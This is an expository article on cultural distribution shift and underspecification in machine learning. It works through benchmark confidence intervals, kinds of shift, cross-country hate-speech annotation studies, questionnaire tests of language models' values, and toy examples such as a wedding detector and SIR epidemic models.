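# Distribution shift across cultures: how strong benchmark scores can hide failures in underspecified models

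## Training data, held-out tests and deployment

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Cultural shift is distribution shift that arises because the people, places or languages in use differ from those in the training data. Suppose a company trains a filter for rude messages on mail from its London office and then uses it in Warsaw. Polish speakers can phrase an offer of help as a command, which English speakers would find rude and replace with a question. If the Warsaw staff carry that habit into their English, the filter will flag kind offers as rude, and tests on London mail may not have revealed the problem. The contrast between Polish and English offers comes from *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the role of culture in natural language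 processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language.

Benchmark scores normally come from a held-out test. Developers set part of their data aside before training and score the finished model on it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that one training procedure can produce many models that have practically the same held-out score but can behave very differently on other kinds of data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model's confidence can match its accuracy well on held-out data but become misleading when the data shift.

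A model with a strong benchmark score can still fail when people use it in a different culture. The cause may be underspecification, meaning that training could have produced any of several models with equally high scores and happened to produce one that fails in the new culture. The cause may also be missing data, or the right answer itself may differ between cultures. Better selection among models may fix underspecification, and more data may fix the gaps, but where the right answer differs, someone has to decide whose answer the model should give.

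### Predictors, distributions and expected error

A predictor, written f, is a rule that turns an input x into an answer f(x). For the mail filter, x is a message and f(x) is either "polite" or "rude". Each message also has a correct label y, usually chosen by a human annotator. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until f(x) agrees with y on most of the training examples.

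The training distribution P describes how often each pair of message and label occurs at the source of the training data. The training set is a finite sample from P. In the example, P covers every message the London office might have sent, with the labels its annotators would have given. The deployment distribution Q describes how often each pair occurs where the model is used. Under cultural shift, Q differs from P because of a change in the messages, the labels, or the balance of polite and rude messages.

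The expected error of f on a distribution is the chance that f gets a fresh example from it wrong:

- error on P = probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from P
- error on Q = probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from Q

Where some mistakes cost more than others, developers average a penalty instead of counting mistakes. The logic stays the same.

Nobody can compute the error on P exactly, because nobody has all of P. A held-out test estimates it by the share of wrong answers on a sample, assuming that every test example is drawn from P independently of the other test examples and the model. Developers then expect a model with a low test error to do similarly well on future examples. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) observe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that practically all empirical evaluation in machine learning depends on this inference. It applies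 only to further examples from P, but a buyer in Warsaw wants to know the error on Q.

### Benchmarks and the stages of training

A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples with a scoring rule that many developers use to compare their models. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks for language models, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the method as a single trick: split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank the models on the test part.

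Developers usually start training a network from random weights and feed it the examples in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so a developer who changes only the seed will get a somewhat different model.

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it web pages. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely.

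The data used at each stage can favour particular places. Hershcovich and colleagues cite C4, a large collection of English web text that over-represents US government institutions and mainstream US media. The filter meant to remove slurs and obscenities from C4 also removed a disproportionate amount of text from and about minorities. In preference training, the model learns the judges' own ideas of which replies are helpful or offensive.

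It is hard to say what P is for a model with this history. Outside evaluators seldom know which texts went into pretraining, and if benchmark questions were among them, the independence assumption fails and the score overstates the model's accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. That population is a workable substitute for P. A mathematics benchmark that American teachers wrote then estimates a model's accuracy on questions such teachers might write, but by itself it gives little evidence of the model's accuracy on questions that teachers in Dhaka might write.

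### What a score of 90% guarantees

Suppose the mail filter labels 9,000 of 10,000 held-out messages correctly, a score of 90%. Another sample of 10,000 from the same office would give a slightly different score, and the formulas that Miller sets out show how different. For right-or-wrong scoring, the standard error (the typical distance between the score on a sample and the accuracy on the whole population) is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score and n the number of examples:

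- standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points
- 95% interval = 90% ± 1.96 × 0.3 points = 90% ± 0.6 points

The 95% confidence interval for the filter's accuracy on P is therefore 89.4% to 90.6%. The "95%" means that if the company repeated the test many times, each time with 10,000 fresh messages from P, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true accuracy. The margin of error shrinks slowly as the test grows, from about ±5.9 points with 100 messages to ±1.9 with 1,000 and ±0.6 with 10,000.

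The formula is also valid only if the questions are drawn independently, and multilingual tests often break that condition. Miller's example is MGSM, a school mathematics benchmark whose 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in one language is more likely to fail it in the others. When Miller allowed for this on real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which made the 95% interval nearly twice as wide as the one the simple formula gives.

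Both calculations depend only on P, not on Q. With a million London messages, the interval would shrink to ± 0.06 points, but the company would know no more about Warsaw than before. Suppose 2% of the London messages come from Polish colleagues, and the filter is right on only half of those and on 90.8% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 90.8%, which comes to 90%. In an office where every message resembles those of the Polish colleagues, the same filter is right half the time. The interval is still correct, but only for the London population. The test data contain evidence of the failure, since a 50% score on 200 messages gives an interval of about 43% to 57%, far below 90%. To find it, however, someone would have had to record who wrote each message and report that group separately. If the London data had contained no such messages, no analysis of the test set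 could have found the problem.

Accuracy can fall even when new test data are collected in much the same way as the original. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. They drew the images from the same larger collection as the original and followed the original labelling instructions. One older network scored 88.5% on the original test, with a 95% interval from 87.9% to 89.2%, but only 77.5% on the new one. The best model tested fell much less, from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its new score was still well below the 95% interval for its original score.

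Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts: sampling error, over-adaptation to a test set that researchers had reused for years, and a true difference between the two distributions. The interval covers only sampling error. They found little sign of over-adaptation and attributed most of the drop to the new images being slightly harder. Their experiment did not vary country or language, so it cannot be used to predict the size of a cultural gap. But given their results, it is unsafe to assume that a gap will be small because two datasets look alike.

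### Culture and its proxies

To measure cultural shift, researchers have to say which culture an example belongs to. Hershcovich and colleagues adopt a broad definition of culture as the way of life that distinguishes one group of people from others, including its objects, food, beliefs, norms and habits of speech. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) read more than 90 papers on culture and language models for *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers relied on proxies, measurable traits that stand in for culture. Geographical region and language were by far the most common.

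Language is a convenient proxy for culture because every text has one, while a user's health system, religion and local customs usually go unstated. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives this explanation and shows what the proxy misses. A medical question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a village health worker in Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who differ in their clinical norms, health beliefs and access to treatment. A language label also tends to mean the standard variety, but Hershcovich and colleagues cite a model built for Algerian Arabic that judged the sentiment of texts better than a general Arabic model did. Conversely, one culture can span several languages, as the fairly homogeneous culture of the Nordic countries does.

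Critics sometimes understate the case for using country as a proxy for culture. Schools, laws and media are mostly national, and official statistics come by country. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) write that the proxy works only if people within a country resemble one another and differ from people in other countries. They pooled 558 studies that had used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire framework for cultural values, and found that about 80% of the variation in these values lay within countries.

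That figure is based on values that people report in surveys, and part of the spread within a country surely reflects personality rather than culture. It shows that a person's country is a poor guide to their values, but this doesn't mean that country is a poor guide to matters that national institutions decide, such as which exam syllabus a pupil follows or what the law requires.

Averages by country or region also hide minorities, just as the London score hid the Polish colleagues. An earlier study by Michael Minkov and Hofstede grouped 64 administrative regions in seven African countries by their survey answers, and 58 (90.6%) clustered with other regions of their own country. Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, objected that regional borders can cut across ethnic groups. If two groups live in equal proportions in two regions, both regions will match the national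 average however much the groups differ. Van Pinxteren therefore sorted people by ethnic group and language. Of 187 groups in 26 countries, 126 (67.4%) clustered with other groups from their own country. All nine of Botswana's groups fell into one cluster, while Zambia's four fell into four different clusters. The two studies used different surveys, so the switch from regions to ethnic groups may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the idea of a "national culture" seems to fit only some countries.

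Income is a less obvious proxy for culture. Taras and colleagues concluded that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and socio-economic classes than of countries. Income also affects what people own, and so what appears in their photographs. But it does not capture language, religion or local custom. Two households with the same earnings in Lagos and Lima may cook, pray and greet visitors differently.

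Some researchers think that better proxies will not be enough. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 cultural benchmarks in *Hire Your Anthropologist!* and object that most of them treat culture as fixed facts or survey answers, whereas anthropologists see it as something that people enact, dispute and change. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue in *Culture is Not Trivia* that much of the work would do better to aim at localization, which means fitting a system to a particular group of users, than at cultural understanding in general. This narrower goal is helpful to someone deciding whether to deploy a model. To evaluate the mail filter, they need a test on messages from the people in the Warsaw office, labelled by colleagues who know what those messages mean, rather than a theory of Polish culture.

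## Three ways data change between cultures

London and Warsaw can differ in what people write, in how often they are rude, and in what counts as rude. A mail filter that fails in Warsaw needs a different repair in each case. Probability notation makes the distinction exact. The training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q both assign a probability p(x, y) to every pair of input and right answer, and this probability splits into factors in two ways:

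- p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)
- p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the frequency of an input and p(y) the frequency of an answer. The vertical bar means "given": p(y|x) is the probability of the answer y among cases with the input x, and p(x|y) is the probability of the input x among cases with the answer y. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of large general-purpose models, define three kinds of distribution shift by the factor that moves:

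- Covariate shift: p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.) Warsaw messages mention Polish holidays and tax forms, but readers in both cities agree on which messages are rude.
- Label shift: p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Rude messages are rarer in Warsaw but read much like rude messages in London.
- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes. A blunt "Sit down and eat" strikes London readers as rude and Warsaw readers as kind.

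Under covariate shift, the same rule is correct in both cultures, so one model could in principle serve both. For example, a stove should be labeled a stove even if it looks very different from the stoves in the training photographs. If the model still fails, the cause may be missing data or underspecification, and more varied data can help with either.

Label shift is easiest to see in medicine. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, contrasts a mosquito bite on a European summer holiday with a bite in a part of Africa where it can mean malaria. Suppose that in both places 90% of people with malaria have a fever, as do 5% of people without it. If one person in 1,000 has malaria in the first place and one in five has it in the second, the chance that a feverish patient has malaria is:

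- first place: 0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 1.8%
- second place: 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 82%

The disease causes the same symptoms in both places, but a model trained in the first would miss most of the cases in the second. So p(y|x) changes under label shift too, but only because the base rate does, so the error can be corrected. A developer who knows the new frequency of each answer can multiply the model's probability for that answer by the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. The model needs no retraining if its probabilities were accurate for the population it was trained on.

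Valdenegro-Toro defines label shift more loosely, as a change in the frequency of answers while the frequency of inputs stays the same. That can happen only if p(y|x) has changed, and the correction above would not generally work.

The most important kind of concept shift between cultures is a change in p(y|x) that differences in base rates don't explain. People in two places give different answers to the same case. For example, "coke" means any soft drink in some regions and one brand in others. Some exam questions, such as those about the law, also have different correct answers in different countries.

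### A gesture that is both rarer and differently meant

Two shifts can occur at once, and one can cause the other. In Thailand, pointing the soles of one's feet at someone is an insult, whereas most Americans attach no meaning to it, so p(y|x) differs between the two countries. Thai people avoid the gesture because of this meaning, so it should also be rarer in Thai photographs than in American ones, which changes p(x) as well.

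When an image filter does badly in Thailand, the developer can't tell from the fall in accuracy whether the inputs have changed, p(x), or the correct labels for the same inputs have, p(y|x). Collecting more Thai photographs deals with the change in p(x). But if American annotators label those photographs, the model will learn the American labels more firmly. To separate the two shifts, the developer can have annotators in both countries label the same photographs. Where they agree, the correct label has not changed and the problem lies in the inputs.

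Written sources are a poor substitute for such a comparison. *Mind the Gesture* (2025), which covers 25 gestures in 85 countries and has annotators' judgements on 288 gesture-country pairs, notes that human-written sources mostly record where a gesture gives offence and seldom where it is harmless. Its researchers therefore asked two language models to suggest countries where gestures that offend Americans are acceptable. Many of the suggestions were wrong, and the researchers could identify those only from the annotators' judgements.

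### One model, two scores

Accuracy can also fall when only the mix of groups changes, as it would for the London filter in an office full of Polish colleagues. Suppose a model is right on 95% of one group's inputs and on 60% of another's. With a 95/5 mix of the two groups in the test set, and a 30/70 mix in deployment, it scores:

- test set: 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%
- deployment: 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% = 70.5%

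Each percentage point of inputs that moves from the first group to the second lowers accuracy by 0.35 points, so a move of 65 percentage points lowers it by 22.75 points, even though the model has not changed.

The test score alone is not enough to run this calculation backwards. A score of 93.25% on the 95/5 mix is compatible with any accuracy on the second group from 0% to 100%, because the first group's accuracy only has to move from 98.2% to 92.9% to compensate. A model with that score could therefore have an accuracy anywhere from 29.4% to 97.9% on the 30/70 mix. Separate scores for the two groups would remove nearly all of this uncertainty, provided that each group's answers come from people who know what is right for that group. If the first group's annotators labelled everything, the 60% measures how often the model agrees with them about the second group's examples, which may differ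 from how often it is right for that group.

### Removing whole countries from the training data

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle countries that are missing from their training data. The benchmark has 1,661 English dialogues in which two characters from different countries argue over a question such as what makes a good neighbour. A language model wrote the dialogues, and the characters' values come from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The model being tested acts as mediator and must choose the turn at which to step in and make a useful remark. Another language model scores the remark from 1 to 5 for how well it follows the recommended strategy.

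Fine-tuning on these dialogues raised the timing accuracy of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 32.7% to 98.1%. To check whether the models had merely memorised patterns in the material, the researchers retrained three of them without part of it, then tested them on that part. One version left out every scenario involving China, Canada or Japan, another left out every scenario built on a survey question about tolerance of neighbours, and a third left out the five most frequent scenario texts. The table gives timing accuracy, with the score for the remark in brackets.

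| Model | Ordinary test | Survey question removed | Scenario texts removed | Countries removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% (4.2) | 97.9% (3.6) | 96.8% (3.8) | 84.2% (2.0) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.9% (4.3) | 95.2% (4.1) | 97.3% (4.1) | 79.4% (2.1) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 91.8% (2.9) | 76.1% (1.8) | 73.9% (2.2) | 39.0% (1.6) |

Removing countries hurt every model the most, in both the timing and the quality of its remarks. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models depend on knowledge of particular countries and that broader coverage would restore the lost performance.

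However, the comparison is unfair. The country version removed 905 scenarios and left at most 756 for training, while the other versions left up to 1,331 and 1,439. Some of the drop may come from training on about half as much data. The experiment has no control that removes 905 scenarios at random, so it cannot show how much of the loss is cultural.

It also provides little evidence about concept shift, because the right answer followed the same rule everywhere. One procedure produced the dialogues and target answers for all the countries. The missing countries mainly cause covariate shift, which more data can fix.

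### Five countries judge the same posts

More London data cannot help with messages that people in Warsaw would label differently. It brings the model's answers closer to those of the London annotators, which count as errors in Warsaw wherever the two cities disagree. If they disagree on a share d of messages, a model that matches the London annotators perfectly scores 1 − d in Warsaw. To measure d, researchers have to ask people in both cities to label the same messages.

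Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts as hate or not hate. To build this dataset, called CREHate, they took 980 posts from an existing, largely American collection and collected 600 more from the other four countries. Five people in each country labelled every post after reading the same United Nations definition of hate speech, and the majority set that country's label.

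All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Among pairs of countries, Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. One post from Singapore complained that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude. The Australian and British majorities called it hate, but the Singaporean majority did not.

A model that reproduced South Africa's labels perfectly would therefore score 74.0% in Singapore. Nor can a model that gives one answer per post satisfy everyone. Four of the five countries agreed on a further 25.5% of posts, which leaves 18.3% that split three to two. The best such a model can do is to side with the larger camp every time. Its average accuracy over the five countries is then:

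- 56.2% × 1 + 25.5% × 0.8 + 18.3% × 0.6 = 87.6%

A late-2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 78.2% accuracy. Of its 21.8 points of error, 12.4 were unavoidable for any model that ignores the country.

Less of this disagreement is cultural than it appears, because the majority view of five people is a noisy measure of a country's opinion. To check this, the researchers pooled the 25 labels for each post, drew two random groups of five regardless of nationality, and compared their majorities, repeating this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts on average, and pairs of countries agreed on 78.8%. Nationality thus accounts for about two percentage points of disagreement in the average pair.

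The difference for Singapore and South Africa is seven points, far more than chance would produce, while annotators from Australia and Britain agreed more often than the random groups did. The cultural effect seems real but concentrated in certain pairs of countries. Part of it may come from recruitment, since annotators in Singapore and the United States were hired through different platforms from the rest.

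Two of the researchers then examined why people disagreed on 400 of the 692 disputed posts. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common single reason, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. Someone who misses sarcasm because they don't know the local context might change the label after an explanation, while someone who fully understands the post and still finds it acceptable has a different standard. CREHate records both as a difference between countries, but two answers are equally legitimate only when they reflect different standards.

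GPT-4 matched the American labels best, at 80.6%, and the Singaporean labels worst, at 74.7%. Noise in the Singaporean labels does not explain the gap, because it remained on posts where all five annotators in a country agreed. On those posts, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. Asking GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" did not improve its accuracy there, which was 73.3%. Newer models may make better use of a country's name in the prompt.

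*Multi3Hate* (2024) extends the comparison to memes, with 300 translated into five languages and labelled in five countries. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compares online hate in three languages within Singapore. The targets differed between languages, but much of the form was common to all three. If that holds elsewhere, a detector trained in one culture may recognise how people express hate in another but still need local data on whom they attack.

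Majority votes can also hide disagreement within a country. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset of posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, and traces 42.6% of all annotator disagreement to the line between hateful and merely offensive. If the training data keep only the majority label, they contain no sign of this disagreement. The problem is harder with slurs that a community has reclaimed for its own use. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes attitudes to them as varied even within a community, so knowing a reader's group may not settle the label either.

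A hate speech detector can fail in a new country even when the local standard is the same. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), legal and cultural definitions of hate speech vary widely, but detectors also often learn shortcuts, such as tying a label to particular words. A detector that relies on shortcuts may do badly in a new country even if people there agree with the original annotators about every post. Researchers can't tell the two causes apart from the detector's score alone, but they can by comparing labels from both countries on the same posts.

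### Questionnaires for models

Hate-speech labels show how well a model matches local judgement on one task. Many researchers have tried to measure this more generally by giving a model a questionnaire designed for people and seeing which country's answers it matches most closely. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind this method on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

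The method assumes that a model's answers are stable. The researchers took 180 opinion questions with human answers from 15 countries and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, such changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries, so the order of the options could matter more than a typical difference between countries. Results were similarly unstable in an indirect test, in which GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the researchers asked the models which version they preferred.

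The method also assumes that a model resembling a country on some issues will resemble it on others. But when Khan and colleagues grouped models and countries by only some of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, the groupings were close to random and depended heavily on which dimensions they included. Finally, many users of the method assume that a prompt can make a model answer as a person from a given country would, but even optimised prompts produced erratic patterns unlike human ones.

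The researchers also revisited a study by Mazeika and colleagues that made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The study's main findings did not hold when indifference was also an option.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the noise directly. They gave twelve models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries along two axes: survival against self-expression, and traditional against secular values. For each model and question they calculated:

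- noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over prompt wordings) / spread between models

In 49 of 117 pairs of model and question (42%), the noise in the model's answers exceeded the differences between models that the researchers want to interpret. A friendly or combative tone in the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved another by only 0.11.

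The ratio is a harsh test because it adds the two kinds of noise in full and would be high for any panel of similar models, however precise their answers. Two of the twelve models refused too many questions to be placed on the map, but the other ten all landed in its self-expressive half, in line with earlier findings of a Western lean. It still seems safe to say which way these models lean, but not which country a given model resembles.

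Questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to what a model tells its users. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The study compared each score with the country's average answer to a related question in the World Values Survey, rescaled to the same range. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, while the advice for Japan was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers.

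Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes in the training data. A simpler possibility is that the model gave everyone much the same advice. Nigeria had the lowest survey score of the ten countries and Japan the highest, so the same advice would seem too individualist for Nigeria and too collectivist for Japan.

The size of the gaps is also uncertain, because the two scoring models agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575), and a national average on divorce is not on the same scale as advice about a marriage. The comparison between languages does not use the survey. When users named their country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. Language evidently affects the advice, but the direction differs between models.

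### Whose answer should the model give?

A gap between a model's advice and the national average is an error only if the model ought to follow the average. For some questions, it clearly should follow local practice. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests models on units of measurement because these are standard within most countries. Each conversation includes hints about the user's country, such as a French shop or telephone number, and the user then asks about a picture. If the picture shows a thermometer, the right answer might be 40 °C for a French user and 104 °F for an American.

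With one or two hints, the best models could nearly always name the country when asked, but they still often gave the wrong unit. When told to work out the user's background first, the larger models largely closed this gap, so their earlier errors came from failing to use knowledge they already had. Once the input includes the country, the right answer no longer varies and the concept shift disappears.

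Whether a model should adapt to local values is a harder question. The argument for adapting is that models serve people all over the world but tend to favour Western cultures, so not adapting leaves that bias in place. Miao and colleagues also warn that a model that adapts too much may reinforce stereotypes and echo chambers, or misread people who belong to two cultures. A national average may also be a poor guide to one person's values, since Taras and colleagues found that values vary a lot within countries. For example, a Nigerian woman who asks whether to give up her career after marriage may be asking because she disagrees with the majority.

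Local norms also change over time. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana et al., 2026) compared 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, each pair covering the same question in the same country in an older and a newer year. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. The researchers asked six models to predict the answers for both years. In 80–87% of the cases where opinion had moved, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the real answers from just one of them. A model that tries to follow local norms may therefore follow those of the wrong decade.

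Showing several views avoids favoring one. This suits advice, where the user makes the final decision, but not content moderation, where a platform must either remove a post or leave it up. Someone must also choose which views to include.

A single standard is predictable, and it can protect a minority in places where most people see nothing wrong with abusing that minority. But critics can fairly ask whose standard it is. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites earlier evidence that datasets and models disproportionately reflect the views of white, Western, college-educated people. A single standard is also hard to apply consistently. CREHate's annotators all used one definition of hate speech, but their countries still disagreed on 43.8% of the posts. Even a platform with one worldwide rule therefore needs local readers to explain what a post means.

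A sensible policy would probably mix these approaches, using local conventions for units, several views for personal advice, and a published rule that local readers apply for moderation. This still leaves cases that involve more than one place. When someone in Warsaw writes to a colleague in London, the company has to decide, before anyone labels the training data, whether to filter the message based on what the sender meant or how the recipient will take it.

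## Underspecification: many models, one test score

A company that trains its mail filter twice can get two filters that score the same on the London test but behave differently in Warsaw, even if people in both cities would label every message the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trace such differences to the pipeline, their term for the full procedure of training and validating a predictor, including the data, the type of model, the training algorithm, the random seed and the check on held-out examples. They call a pipeline underspecified if it could produce many different predictors that do equally well on the held-out test.

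Let F be the set of predictors that a type of model can express, for example every possible setting of a network's weights. A predictor's expected error on P is the average penalty for its answers on fresh examples from P. The near-optimal set, F*, contains the predictors that the pipeline could return and whose expected error on P is at or near the lowest. How near it must be depends on the use. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point may matter for a cancer test but not for a photo album.

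The models in F* score almost the same on a held-out test, and D'Amour and colleagues note that people often treat such models as equivalent. But if the models behave differently on Q, an arbitrary choice such as the random seed can determine which behaviour users get.

### A wedding detector with two cues

Suppose a company trains a model to find weddings in photographs, using two cues. The cue x1 is +1 if the photograph shows a wedding ceremony and −1 if it doesn't. The cue x2 is +1 if someone wears a white dress and −1 if nobody does. The right answer y equals x1, because the ceremony is what makes the event a wedding. Half the training photographs show weddings, every bride in them wears white, and nobody wears a white dress anywhere else, so x2 always equals x1. The model's answer is a weighted sum of the cues:

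- f(x) = w1x1 + w2x2
- in training, f(x) = (w1 + w2)x1, because x2 = x1

Every model with w1 + w2 = 1 is therefore perfect in training and on any held-out test from the same source. Now the company sells the model in a country where brides often wear red and guests at other parties often wear white. Suppose that the dress there is independent of the ceremony, and that both cues still have mean 0 and variance 1. Since 1 − w1 = w2, the error is:

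- y − f(x) = x1 − w1x1 − w2x2 = w2(x1 − x2)
- average squared error = w2² × (1 + 1) = 2w2²

For weights between 0 and 1, the error ranges from 0 to 2. The last column of the table below gives the share of photographs the model gets right if the company reads positive answers as "wedding" and negative answers as "no wedding", and tosses a coin when the answer is zero.

| Weight on ceremony (w1) | Weight on dress (w2) | Squared error in training | Squared error in new country | Correct in new country |
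|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.125 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 50% |

A model that predicted 0 for every photograph would have a squared error of 1, so relying on the dress alone is worse than ignoring the photograph. A million more training photographs from the same source wouldn't help, because x2 would equal x1 in all of them.

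The random seed can determine which model training produces. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The training error here is (1 − w1 − w2)², which depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step changes both by the same amount and preserves the difference between them. Starting weights of 0.6 and −0.4 end at 1 and 0, giving a model that uses only the ceremony. Swapping the starting weights gives a model that uses only the dress.

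Averaging many such models helps only somewhat. If w2 is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, individual models have a squared error of 0.67 on average in the new country. Averaging their predictions reduces it to 0.5, but the best single model has no error. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) compares this practice to averaging contradictory causal theories that fit the data equally well, which rarely gives the right theory.

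Genetic risk scores can be underspecified in a similar way. Nearby genetic variants tend to pass from parent to child together, so several variants can predict a trait equally well in one population even if only one of them affects it. In another population, the same variants may occur together less often. D'Amour and colleagues built many scores that differed only in which of these interchangeable variants they used. The scores performed similarly for British people, but their performance varied more for non-British people.

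### Two epidemics with the same first weeks

Even a model with two unknown numbers can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model that divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. β is how many people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and D is the average length of an infection in days. In the first weeks nearly everyone is susceptible, so the infected share of the population grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference, not β and D separately.

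The peak depends on their product, R0 = βD, the number of people whom one early case infects in total. As Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, explain, infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0. The model's equations then give the infected share at the peak as 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0. Two pairs of values that fit the same early data lead to very different peaks:

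- β = 0.3 and D = 10 days: growth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day, R0 = 3, peak 30% infected
- β = 0.7 and D = 2 days: growth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 a day, R0 = 1.4, peak 4.5% infected

The training data P are the early weeks and the deployment data Q are the later ones. Both pairs would get the same score on a held-out test of randomly chosen early days. A health department that used the second pair when the first was true would prepare for less than a sixth of the infections at the peak.

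The pairs also give different predictions about policy. If a lockdown halves β, the first epidemic still grows, at 0.05 a day, while the second shrinks at 0.15 a day. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) likewise concludes that early data are a poor basis for forecasting the effect of prevention or treatment.

With noisy data, the problem can persist beyond the early weeks. Melikechi and colleagues simulated an epidemic with R0 = 3 in a population of ten million, added noise to the daily counts, and estimated β and the recovery rate 1/D from each of 1,000 such datasets. The estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran until more than half the population had caught the disease. Doctors could narrow this range by recording how long patients stay infectious, as well as counting cases.

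### A shift aimed at one model

The tie in each example is easy to see. To show that ties can also arise where none is obvious, D'Amour and colleagues analysed a random-feature model, a simplified neural network. Its first layer multiplies the inputs by fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the final layer. Large enough copies with different random weights, trained on the same data, have practically the same expected error on P.

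The researchers then used one copy's random weights to design a shift in the inputs that would increase its error. The shift tripled that copy's error but barely increased the error of equally accurate copies. Each copy has its own weak points, so one copy's good performance under a shift is little evidence that the others will also perform well.

This proves that harmful shifts exist, but it doesn't show how often they occur. A cultural shift, such as one involving Indian weddings, isn't designed to make a particular network fail. It may expose none of the copies' weaknesses, or it may expose one that they all share.

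### Other causes of the same failure

An overfitted model has learned accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new examples from the same source. The held-out test is designed to detect this, and training on more data from P usually reduces it. An underspecified pipeline, however, can produce models that score perfectly on the held-out test, as the wedding detectors do.

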